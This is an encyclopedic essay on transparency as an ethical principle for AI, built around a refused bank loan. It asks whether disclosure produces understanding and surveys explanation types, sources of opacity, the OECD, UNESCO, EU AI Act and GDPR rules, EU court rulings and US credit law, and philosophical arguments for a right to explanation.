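# Transparency as an ethical principle for AI, and whether disclosure leads to understanding

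## Disclosure, explanation and understanding

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the principle that people should be able to learn that an AI system is in use, what it can and cannot do, and how it reaches its outputs. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers by computer, and most ethical frameworks for AI now include some version of it. These frameworks place the duty on the organisations that build and run the systems. They also assume that people who receive this information will understand the decisions that concern them.

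Researchers often treat "transparency", "interpretability", "understandability" and "explainability" as synonyms, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies. Using the same words for giving information and for understanding it makes it easy to miss the assumption that one leads to the other.

### A refused loan

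A woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank runs her details through a model and refuses. She wants to know what weighed most against her, what change would help, and how often the model is wrong about people like her.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter of the kind she might receive, written by Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It puts the applicant's likelihood of being a credit risk at 70%, against an approval threshold of 25%. The strongest factor was the length of the loan, since she asked for 48 months and approved applicants average around 18. Her low bank balance came next, while her credit history counted slightly in her favour. The letter ends with advice to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months.

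This is an explanation, an account of why a system gave a particular output, though the word also covers accounts of how a system behaves in general. It answers her first question but only half answers her second, because it does not show that an 18-month loan would have brought her from 70% to below 25%. A ranking of what counted most is a feature-importance explanation. She would need a counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have reversed the result. The letter does not address her third question.

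For that she has to look to what the bank publishes about the model as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's website gives the model's accuracy for her age group as 80%, and that the figure comes from 1,000 applicants:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 640 | 40 | 680 |
| Refused | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 640 good payers and 160 bad ones, so the published figure of 80% is correct. But it would have the bank refuse 320 people, 160 of whom would have repaid. She is among the refused, and the model is wrong about half of them. (In practice the bank has to estimate the figures in the "Refused" row, because it can't observe whether people it refused would have repaid.) The bank has told her nothing false, but if she takes the published figure to mean that her own refusal is 80% likely to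 be sound, she overestimates that likelihood by thirty percentage points.

The bank has made a disclosure, which means it has given out information about a system, whether or not anyone reads or understands it. Understanding is the applicant's ability to draw correct conclusions about the system or the decision, including what would change it and when it is likely to be wrong. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, makes a similar distinction between knowledge, which is stored information, and understanding, which involves connecting and applying it. It also discusses the "illusion of explanatory depth", psychologists' name for people's tendency to overrate how well they understand something. The applicant may well finish the letter feeling that she understands it. But the letter also mentions that most approved applicants have either healthier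 balances or no current account in the assessment, and she can't tell from it whether she should close her account. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) included this difficulty in its test by asking people what a loan applicant could change to reach a given score and offering "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer. A later section discusses how to measure understanding in general.

An explanation can also be clear but wrong. Lenders in many places must by law give reasons for refusing a loan, but *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) suggests that these reasons may not match what the lender's model computed, because the lender may construct them afterwards.

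Some researchers would not separate explanation from understanding so sharply. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), explanation is an interaction rather than a property of statements, and what counts as an explanation depends on what the recipient needs and already knows. This is reasonable, since a letter explains nothing to someone who cannot read the language it is written in. Taken strictly, though, this view makes it nearly true by definition that explanations produce understanding, because an account that failed to do so would not count as an explanation. Keeping the terms separate lets researchers test whether explanations produce understanding.

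### Why the builders cannot read off the reasons

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. The bank's engineers collected records of past loans, chose a measure of error, and ran a procedure that adjusted the function's internal numbers until its predictions matched the recorded outcomes. Nobody wrote a rule about 48-month loans. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the internal numbers are called weights, and they are the strengths of the connections between many simple processing units arranged in layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. The engineers can print out every weight, but no single weight stands for "loan too long", and the relation between inputs and outputs can be too complicated for anyone to state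 in a sentence. Some lenders use simpler models called scorecards, which just add up points for each factor, and anyone with the card can follow them.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of text. They then train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is text produced while working towards an answer. The training task is a poor guide to what the trained model can do. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes systems that show abstraction, planning and problem-solving in many steps, but that their creators do not fully understand. It adds that no systematic mathematical theory yet explains how such networks form internal concepts. A language model can take any text as input, so there is no short list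 of factors to rank, as there is for a credit model with fixed inputs and a single number as its output.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take networks apart to work out their internal mechanisms. They have made some progress, but Barez and colleagues report that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour, and that the most fine-grained ones can need more computing power than is practical for the largest models. They also describe attempts to explain how networks carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. This was a narrow mathematical task with known right answers, unlike a bank's lending decisions.

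### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to someone when its workings are hidden from them. Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that writers on algorithms had conflated three causes of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the system's own complexity. Disclosure affects each cause differently.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity, and disclosure removes it by definition. The bank knows what its model takes into account but withholds it, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. In *What's happening inside the black box?*, a commentary on Burrell's paper, John Danaher (2016) observes that people can reveal what they have deliberately hidden, though powerful interests stand in the way.

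Disclosure does not fix a lack of expertise. If the bank published its source code, most applicants would understand no more than before. Danaher proposes better schooling and, following Burrell, specialist journalists who can explain technical material to the public. Disclosing information in plain language also helps, but someone must decide what to leave out.

A model can be too complex for even experts to understand. Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that some people who could in principle understand a machine cannot do so in practice, because it has too many connections for anyone to go through. Even if a developer keeps nothing secret and publishes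 every weight, the model is as opaque as before.

Danaher thinks the only cure is to redesign systems so that they do not depend on mechanisms of this sort. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that systems able to explain themselves could address both complexity and lack of expertise, though secrecy might be harder to overcome. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cure. An explanation simple enough to follow must leave out most of a complex mechanism, and the person who receives it cannot check what is missing.

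Still, much useful information does not depend on understanding a model's inner workings. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people exaggerate how far technical opacity rules out useful disclosure, since a deployer can publish a system's objectives, training data and error rates across groups however complicated the model is. They add that the deployer usually chose the complicated model. In the loan case, the bank can answer the question about errors without knowing how the model works. It can also rerun the application with a term of 18 months instead of 48 to find out whether a shorter loan would have helped. But if the model is complex, the bank cannot fully and faithfully explain why the score was 70%.

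### Who is asking

The loan applicant is an affected person, someone about whom a decision is made using a system's output. She does not use the system herself. The loan officer who sees the score is the user, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The developer may be another company. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) credits this fourfold division to Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*. Other writers use different terms, such as Cofone and Strandburg's "decision-subjects" for affected persons, and in everyday speech the applicant would be a "user" of the bank. One person can also be both user and affected person, as when somebody asks a chatbot about their own symptoms.

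The loan officer needs to know when to overrule the score, the bank needs to know whether the model loses money or breaks the law, and the applicant needs to know about one decision and whether it was fair. A single document is unlikely to serve all three. For this reason, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, define a system as transparent to people in a given role to the degree that it can answer the questions they have a legitimate reason to ask. They developed the idea using an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it, and they insist that "why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a whole process, of which the algorithm is one part. The refusal letter supports this view, because the model produced the 70% but somebody, presumably at the bank, chose the 25%, and a developer explaining the model could not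 account for that choice.

Brännström and colleagues' definition also shows that an organisation can disclose only what it knows, however well it presents the information. If the bank has never worked out its error rate for people like the applicant, it cannot disclose that rate, even if it is willing to. They deliberately leave aside whether the person who gets an answer understands it.

### The argument in four premises

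The argument that transparency will help people has several steps, which its supporters rarely write out. Here, a limitation means either a condition under which a system performs worse than its users would otherwise expect or a task it is unfit for.

1. Developers and deployers truthfully disclose a system's limitations and how it decides.
2. Users and affected persons notice and take in what the developers and deployers disclose.
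3. This gives them true beliefs about the system and the decision.
4. Those beliefs let them rely on the system well, contest its decisions or refuse it.

The conclusion is that disclosure leaves people better able to rely on AI systems appropriately, to challenge them and to refuse to use them. Relying on a system appropriately means following its advice when it is better than one's own judgement, and not otherwise.

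The closest published model to this is the one Langer and colleagues proposed for research on explanations. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) reduces it to a short chain in which a method of explanation supplies information, the information helps someone understand, and the understanding helps to satisfy whatever that person wanted from the system. The four premises include two conditions that the short version leaves implicit, that the information is true and that somebody pays attention to it.

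Each premise depends on the ones before it, so the argument fails if any of them does. The bank's accuracy figure may be out of date. The applicant may never open the letter. She may read that the model is 80% accurate and conclude that her refusal was probably right. Or she may fully understand her position but find that the bank hears no appeals and every other lender in town uses the same model. Partial failures also add up. If nine in ten of the people who reached each step got through it, about 66 in 100 would get through all four.

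In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three weaknesses in laws that require developers to describe their training data. The laws may not require the information that their stated purpose calls for, and there may be no one checking that developers' descriptions are accurate. Even an accurate description may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

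A break in this chain would defeat this argument for disclosure but not others. An error rate that no applicant ever reads can still be useful to a regulator, a journalist or a court. Cofone and Strandburg base much of their case for disclosure on the public's need to oversee the people who run such systems, and that case does not depend on whether the woman with the refusal letter understands what is disclosed.

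## How ethics guidelines and laws define transparency

Between about 2016 and 2019, companies, governments and other bodies published dozens of guidelines on AI ethics, and transparency was the most common principle in them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents and found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and avoiding harm in 60. No principle appeared in all 84.

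Transparency appeared in most of the guidelines, but its meaning varied. Jobin and colleagues found it in 73 of 84 by counting eight terms as transparency, including "disclosure" and "understandability". Their count therefore included both guidelines that called for companies to publish information and guidelines that called for decisions people could understand. Many documents called for developers and deployers to disclose more, but they differed widely on what should be disclosed. Jobin and colleagues cite seven that called for disclosure of limitations and three that called for source code. Others called for information about how organisations use data, who is responsible for a system, or how much money goes into AI. Seven of 84 is a small share, given how often people now describe openness about limitations as standard practice. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were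 the main supporters of audits as a remedy, while private companies mostly suggested technical solutions.

Later reviews reached different figures. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) summarise two of them in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, their own review of 200 documents. Thilo Hagendorff found transparency in 68% of 21 documents, behind accountability, privacy and justice at 77% each. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found it in 94% of 36 documents. These figures don't show a trend, because the reviewers chose and sorted their documents differently. For example, Hagendorff left out most company policies, and Fjeld's team treated transparency and explainability as a single theme. Fjeld's team also warned that documents can share a principle but describe it in opposite ways. In Hagendorff's sample, only 9% proposed technical means of putting their principles into practice.

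### Three guidelines and a technical standard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. Principle 1.3 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in the version revised in May 2024, has four clauses. Those who develop or run AI systems should provide meaningful information in order to:

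1. foster a general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations;
2. make people aware when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work;
3. help people affected by an output to understand it, through plain information about the data, factors or logic behind it, where this is "feasible and useful";
4. enable people whom an output harms to challenge it.

All four clauses set a duty to provide information. The purpose is understanding, but a company that published a clear and accurate page about its system would have met the duty even if most readers misread it. The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, moves from understanding to information within two sentences. It defines explainability as enabling people to understand how an outcome came about, and adds that this entails giving them easy-to-understand information.

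The commentary also limits the principle. Transparency does not generally extend to source code or private datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. For some systems, requiring explanations may reduce accuracy, and the cost may burden small firms most. An organisation that explains an outcome can choose to give the main factors, the deciding factors, the data or logic, or the reason why a similar-looking case came out differently.

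UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, went further in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation says people should know when an AI system makes or informs a decision about them. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a named member of staff who can correct it, which the OECD principle doesn't provide for. If the effects on someone are lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise serious, the decision should come with a meaningful explanation, without the person having to ask. UNESCO also differs from the OECD on source code, since it says transparency may require sharing code or datasets when a system seriously threatens human rights. The Recommendation's aim for transparency is to give each audience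 suitable information "to enable their understanding and foster trust".

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, divide transparency into three parts. Traceability means documenting the data, labelling and algorithms so that people, mostly engineers and auditors, can later find out why a system made a mistake. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it. For the refused loan, those decisions would include the bank's choice of a 25% threshold. Anyone whose life a system significantly affects should be able to demand an explanation suited to their expertise. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and telling users what it can and cannot do, possibly with a figure for its accuracy.

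In 2020 the same group published a checklist that organisations can use to assess themselves. One of its questions is whether the organisation continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the system's decisions. The OECD and UNESCO principles include no such test of understanding. However, the checklist is voluntary, and the question covers only users, so a bank could survey all its loan officers without asking any applicants whether they understand the decisions made about them.

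Engineers need something they can check in a product, and the IEEE, a professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, wrote a standard for that purpose. IEEE 7001-2021 treats transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a particular audience. The information must be honest, bear on the causes of what the system did, and come in a form that means something to that audience. The standard distinguishes five audiences: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each. The levels for users run as follows:

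| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Documentation with general principles and example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

A tester can check whether a product has the function a level requires. Level 4 is close to a counterfactual explanation, since a loan officer could ask what the score would be for an 18-month loan. But the levels measure what a system offers, so a product could reach level 5 while its users remained confused.

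### The AI Act

Unlike these four texts, the EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and assessing people's creditworthiness, and systems built into products already covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls developers "providers".

Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances in which using it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Among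 the Act's rules for high-risk systems, this is the most detailed duty to disclose limitations. It comes close to a duty to bring about understanding, because the design itself must make interpretation possible, but the intended reader is an organisation such as a bank or a hospital.

Article 50 is meant to help people recognise AI and to reduce the risk of deception, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, it covers systems that interact directly with people, systems that generate synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes or generated text on matters of public interest. Depending on the case, the developer or the deployer must tell people or mark the content. For example, a bank that puts a chatbot on its website must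 make sure customers know it is a chatbot, unless that is obvious, but Article 50 does not require the bank to explain anything the chatbot tells them.

Article 86 gives affected persons a "right to explanation of individual decision-making". They can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a human took part, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

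### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that timetable when it entered into force on 27 July. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the legislators concluded that keeping the old date would raise costs too much.

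The start date for Article 50 did not change. The only exception was for developers whose content-generating systems were already on the market, who had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content. On 20 July the European Commission issued guidance on the article, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which it would formally adopt once all the language versions were ready.

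Article 13 has new application dates. It belongs to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the amended text of *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date.

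It is less clear whether applicants can already rely on Article 86. It belongs to Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the general date applies wherever the Act sets no specific one. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being "high-risk", and most of Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already part of the Act.

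A second provision favours the bank more clearly. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were in service before Chapter III's date of application only if those systems later undergo significant changes in design. On a literal reading, a bank with a credit model in service today owes nobody an explanation under Article 86, and this will remain true after December 2027 unless the model's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention Article 86 and gives December 2027 for the Annex III rules as a whole. Few people can therefore rely on the right to an explanation yet.

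| Article | Who must act | Who receives the information | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 50 | Developer or deployer | People who meet the system or its content | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person, on request | 2 August 2026, but probably not for systems already in service |

The Omnibus also weakened the only duty in the Act that concerned what people know. Article 4 had required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way. Developers and deployers must now take measures to help staff develop that literacy. The European Parliament and Council added that no one has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. An organisation can therefore comply by offering a course, regardless of what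 its staff learn.

### The GDPR and the argument over explanations

Much of the EU law that already protects loan applicants is older than the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data whether or not AI is involved. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that obtains someone's data to tell them about automated decision-making, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to request the same information, even after a decision has been made. Article 12 requires the organisation to communicate concisely, intelligibly and in plain language.

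These duties apply mainly to the decisions described in Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person has a right not to be subject to such a decision unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

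The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not legally binding. Scholars therefore disagreed over whether the GDPR grants a full right to an explanation or a much more limited right to information, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts. Many also doubted that a right to an explanation would achieve much if it existed. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a common reason was that many kinds of automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules.

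One gap concerned credit agencies. An agency that only supplied a score could claim that the lender made the decision, while the lender could claim not to know how the agency had calculated it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment left open what the agency must then tell the person being scored.

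### A ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had produced the assessment.

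CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough.

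CK challenged the city's decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's minimum list contained:

- the personal data the company had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. There was good reason to check. The information the company had sent CK showed her to have very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led the operator to refuse her. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR requires. (The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to resolve the dispute, as the CJEU's *Automated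 credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, points out.)

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR grants a "genuine right to an explanation". The court began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently in other language versions. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one a word for "relevant", and the German one a word that can suggest both intelligibility and value. The court decided that these senses complement each other. A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that lets the person understand which data it used and how.

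Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the processing even if it is complex. The national court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient, meaning a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the one the company had shown CK, the company must also explain the difference.

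The judges reasoned from the same premises as the general argument for transparency. They held that people need the information mainly so that they can contest a decision, and that the right to contest would not fully protect someone who could not first understand the reasons. Understanding is therefore part of the law's purpose. However, the legal test is whether a person could understand the explanation, and a company does not have to find out whether the person did.

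The ruling also departs from the expert's list, which was meant to let CK verify the company's account. The CJEU's standard is meant to let her follow that account, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose the company told her that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. She could understand this at once, but she could not tell whether it was true. With the formula and a year of other people's scores, she might have been able to check, if she found someone to do the mathematics. The words "actually applied" make it unlawful to give her an invented reason, but she would have little means of detecting one from a short explanation.

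A regulator or a court can do more of this checking, and the ruling on trade secrets gives them access. If a company believes that the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. It should not refuse to tell the person anything at all. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case, so a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

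*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the EU with India and concludes that the EU's right to an explanation is now substantive, while Indian law provides no such right.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. The lender must give the principal reasons, and if it used a scoring system, these must be factors that the system actually scored. It is not enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal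 standards.

This duty covers more decisions than the GDPR's, because it applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. The lender must also tell the applicant that she was refused, and either give the reasons or tell her she has a right to them, so she does not have to know the law to learn this. But a lender can meet this duty to disclose without giving the applicant much understanding of the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. The commentary's example is a notice that gives "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence", which leaves the applicant to guess whether a longer or shorter residence would have been better.

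### What the refused applicant can demand

The loan applicant wanted to know the main reasons for her refusal, what she could change, and how often the model is wrong about people like her. Suppose first that she lives in the EU and writes to the bank in December 2026.

Article 50 of the AI Act does not help her, because she filled in an application and never dealt with a chatbot or synthetic content. Article 86 would suit her case, but the bank's model was already in service, so the exemption for older systems probably applies. That leaves the GDPR, where her position depends on what the loan officer does. If the officer simply follows the score, she can argue that the decision was solely automated and demand an explanation under Article 15. SCHUFA concerned scores from an outside agency, but the reasoning seems to apply to a bank that follows its own model just as closely. If the officer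 weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it, the bank can reply that a person made the decision. She could then still obtain a copy of her data, but perhaps not an explanation of the model's logic.

A newer law may close this gap for her. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person also took part. They can also give the lender their own view and ask it to review the decision. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so her rights depend on whether her country has done so on time. Courts have had little chance to interpret the rules. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* suggests that the GDPR's similar wording is an important guide to what such an explanation must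 contain, but notes that not everyone agrees.

If she does have a right to an explanation, the bank must answer her first question by at least telling her which data it used and how. The refusal letter described earlier would largely do this. To answer her second question, the bank could add, for instance, that it would have approved a 24-month loan with everything else unchanged. The CJEU's ruling indicates that such an answer can be enough. But the bank may use another intelligible form instead, so she might receive a clear account of the factors and still not know what to change.

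If she lives in the United States, she is entitled to the principal reasons for the decision, regardless of how much the loan officer contributed to it. The bank could comply with a notice that listed "length of loan" and "account balance". This would answer her first question in general terms but not her second, because she would not learn that 48 months was too long, or by how much.

None of these rules entitles her to an answer to the third question. The EU's rights to an explanation cover how her own case was handled, and the American duty covers the reasons for her refusal, so a bank can satisfy either without mentioning an error rate. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, since it will require developers to tell the bank how accurate a system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. But it does not require the bank to show her these figures. The developers'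 duty starts in December 2027 for credit models, with the same exemption for systems already in service.

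## Why people are thought to be owed transparency

The bank may have a moral duty to tell the loan applicant more than the law requires, depending on what makes transparency valuable.

Transparency might have intrinsic value, meaning that it is valuable in itself. In that case, an organisation that hides how it makes decisions does something wrong even if nobody is worse off. Or transparency might have only instrumental value, meaning that it is valuable only for what it brings about, such as fewer unfair loan refusals. Suppose a bank publishes a clear and honest page about its lending model and nobody ever reads it. The bank has still done something good if transparency has intrinsic value, but the page has achieved nothing if that value is only instrumental.

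### A condition for other principles

In *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) describe transparency as a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle in itself. It can make ethical principles easier or harder to honour. In their view, a disclosure matters ethically only through its relation to an ethical principle. Many disclosures have no ethical significance at all, as when an operating system notifies its user that an email has arrived.

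Transparency supports other ethical principles in two ways. The first is by providing the information that some principles require. Nobody can honour accountability, safety, welfare or informed consent without it. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow-outs, drivers' safety depended on the company telling the public. The second applies to privacy and copyright, which restrict the flow of information. Transparency supports them when an organisation tells people what the restrictions are, for instance in a consent form that states who may see a patient's records.

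Disclosure can also damage the same principles if the information is false, partial or excessive. The bank's accuracy figure of 80% is true, but it could lead the applicant to think the decision to refuse her was sounder than it was. Turilli and Floridi therefore reject both full disclosure and complete secrecy as general policies, and want organisations to judge the likely consequences case by case. They also want organisations to disclose how they produced their information, so the bank would have to say which figures in its error table are estimates.

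Their argument does not quite rule out that transparency has intrinsic value. The email example shows that some disclosures have no moral value, but telling a woman honestly how you have judged her may be a way of respecting her, whatever she does with the information.

### Information that people can check

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave an influential warning against treating openness as good in itself. Her BBC Reith Lectures asked why the British public reported so little trust in institutions that were publishing more than ever. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, answers that transparency removes secrecy, while the real enemy of trust is deception. Publishing more does little to stop people from deceiving, and may encourage it, because those who know that their words will become public may write something bland or evasive. (Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*,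 develops this into an argument that transparency distorts expert work, which a later section covers.)

On O'Neill's account, people need information that they can trace to a source and check. A large amount of material that nobody can sort gives them no better grounds for trust than they had before. Her *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* argues that transparency is an effective antidote to secrecy but too weak a standard for effective communication.

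Her historical evidence is weak, as she partly admits. She doubts that the polls show a real loss of trust, since people who say they distrust doctors still want operations. If trust did not fall, transparency cannot have reduced it. But her claim about checking does not depend on the polls. The Austrian phone customer CK, for example, could do little with what the credit agency sent her because she could not check it.

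A Royal Society study group on scientific data set a similar standard: data must be accessible, intelligible, assessable and reusable. A member of the group wrote in *an intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that large-scale disclosure usually fails to meet this standard, and that preparing data properly costs between 1% and 10% of research funding. Someone must also have the skill to check the information. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that holding algorithms to account requires a critical audience. That audience could be a journalist or a regulator, so information can be assessable even if the applicant cannot assess it.

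### The argument from self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares their position to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is supposed to have committed. She argues that people in such positions have a moral right to an explanation, separate from any legal one. Her argument has four premises:

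1. People who are subject to powerful institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, to plan around the rules, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

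The premise about institutions limits Vredenburgh's argument to bodies that punish people or control goods they can hardly do without, such as credit and work. These bodies have authority over people and know more about their own rules than outsiders do. Their power over someone who can't avoid them is legitimate only if she has a chance to follow their rules and correct their errors. People don't need this protection from a system that recommends films.

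Opacity threatens all the abilities that make up self-advocacy. An applicant who doesn't know that the length of the loan affects the decision can't plan for it or tell whether she has grounds for an appeal. Vredenburgh's argument applies equally to offices staffed by people, which can be just as opaque.

The premise that explanations work better than other information is harder to establish. Vredenburgh tests it on the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 without getting any. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Nobody had explained anything to Behm, so a sceptic could say that a piece of evidence was enough, but Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position have no lawyer for a father and would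 not have seen what the score meant. To object to a factor, people need to know why the decision-maker thinks it relevant. For example, an employer that rejects someone for a low credit score may be treating the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which is doubtful, but a candidate who knows only that her credit score counted is unlikely to realise this.

She concludes that institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can criticise the rule or its application. A causal explanation states what people generally have to do to get the result they want, so that they can plan.

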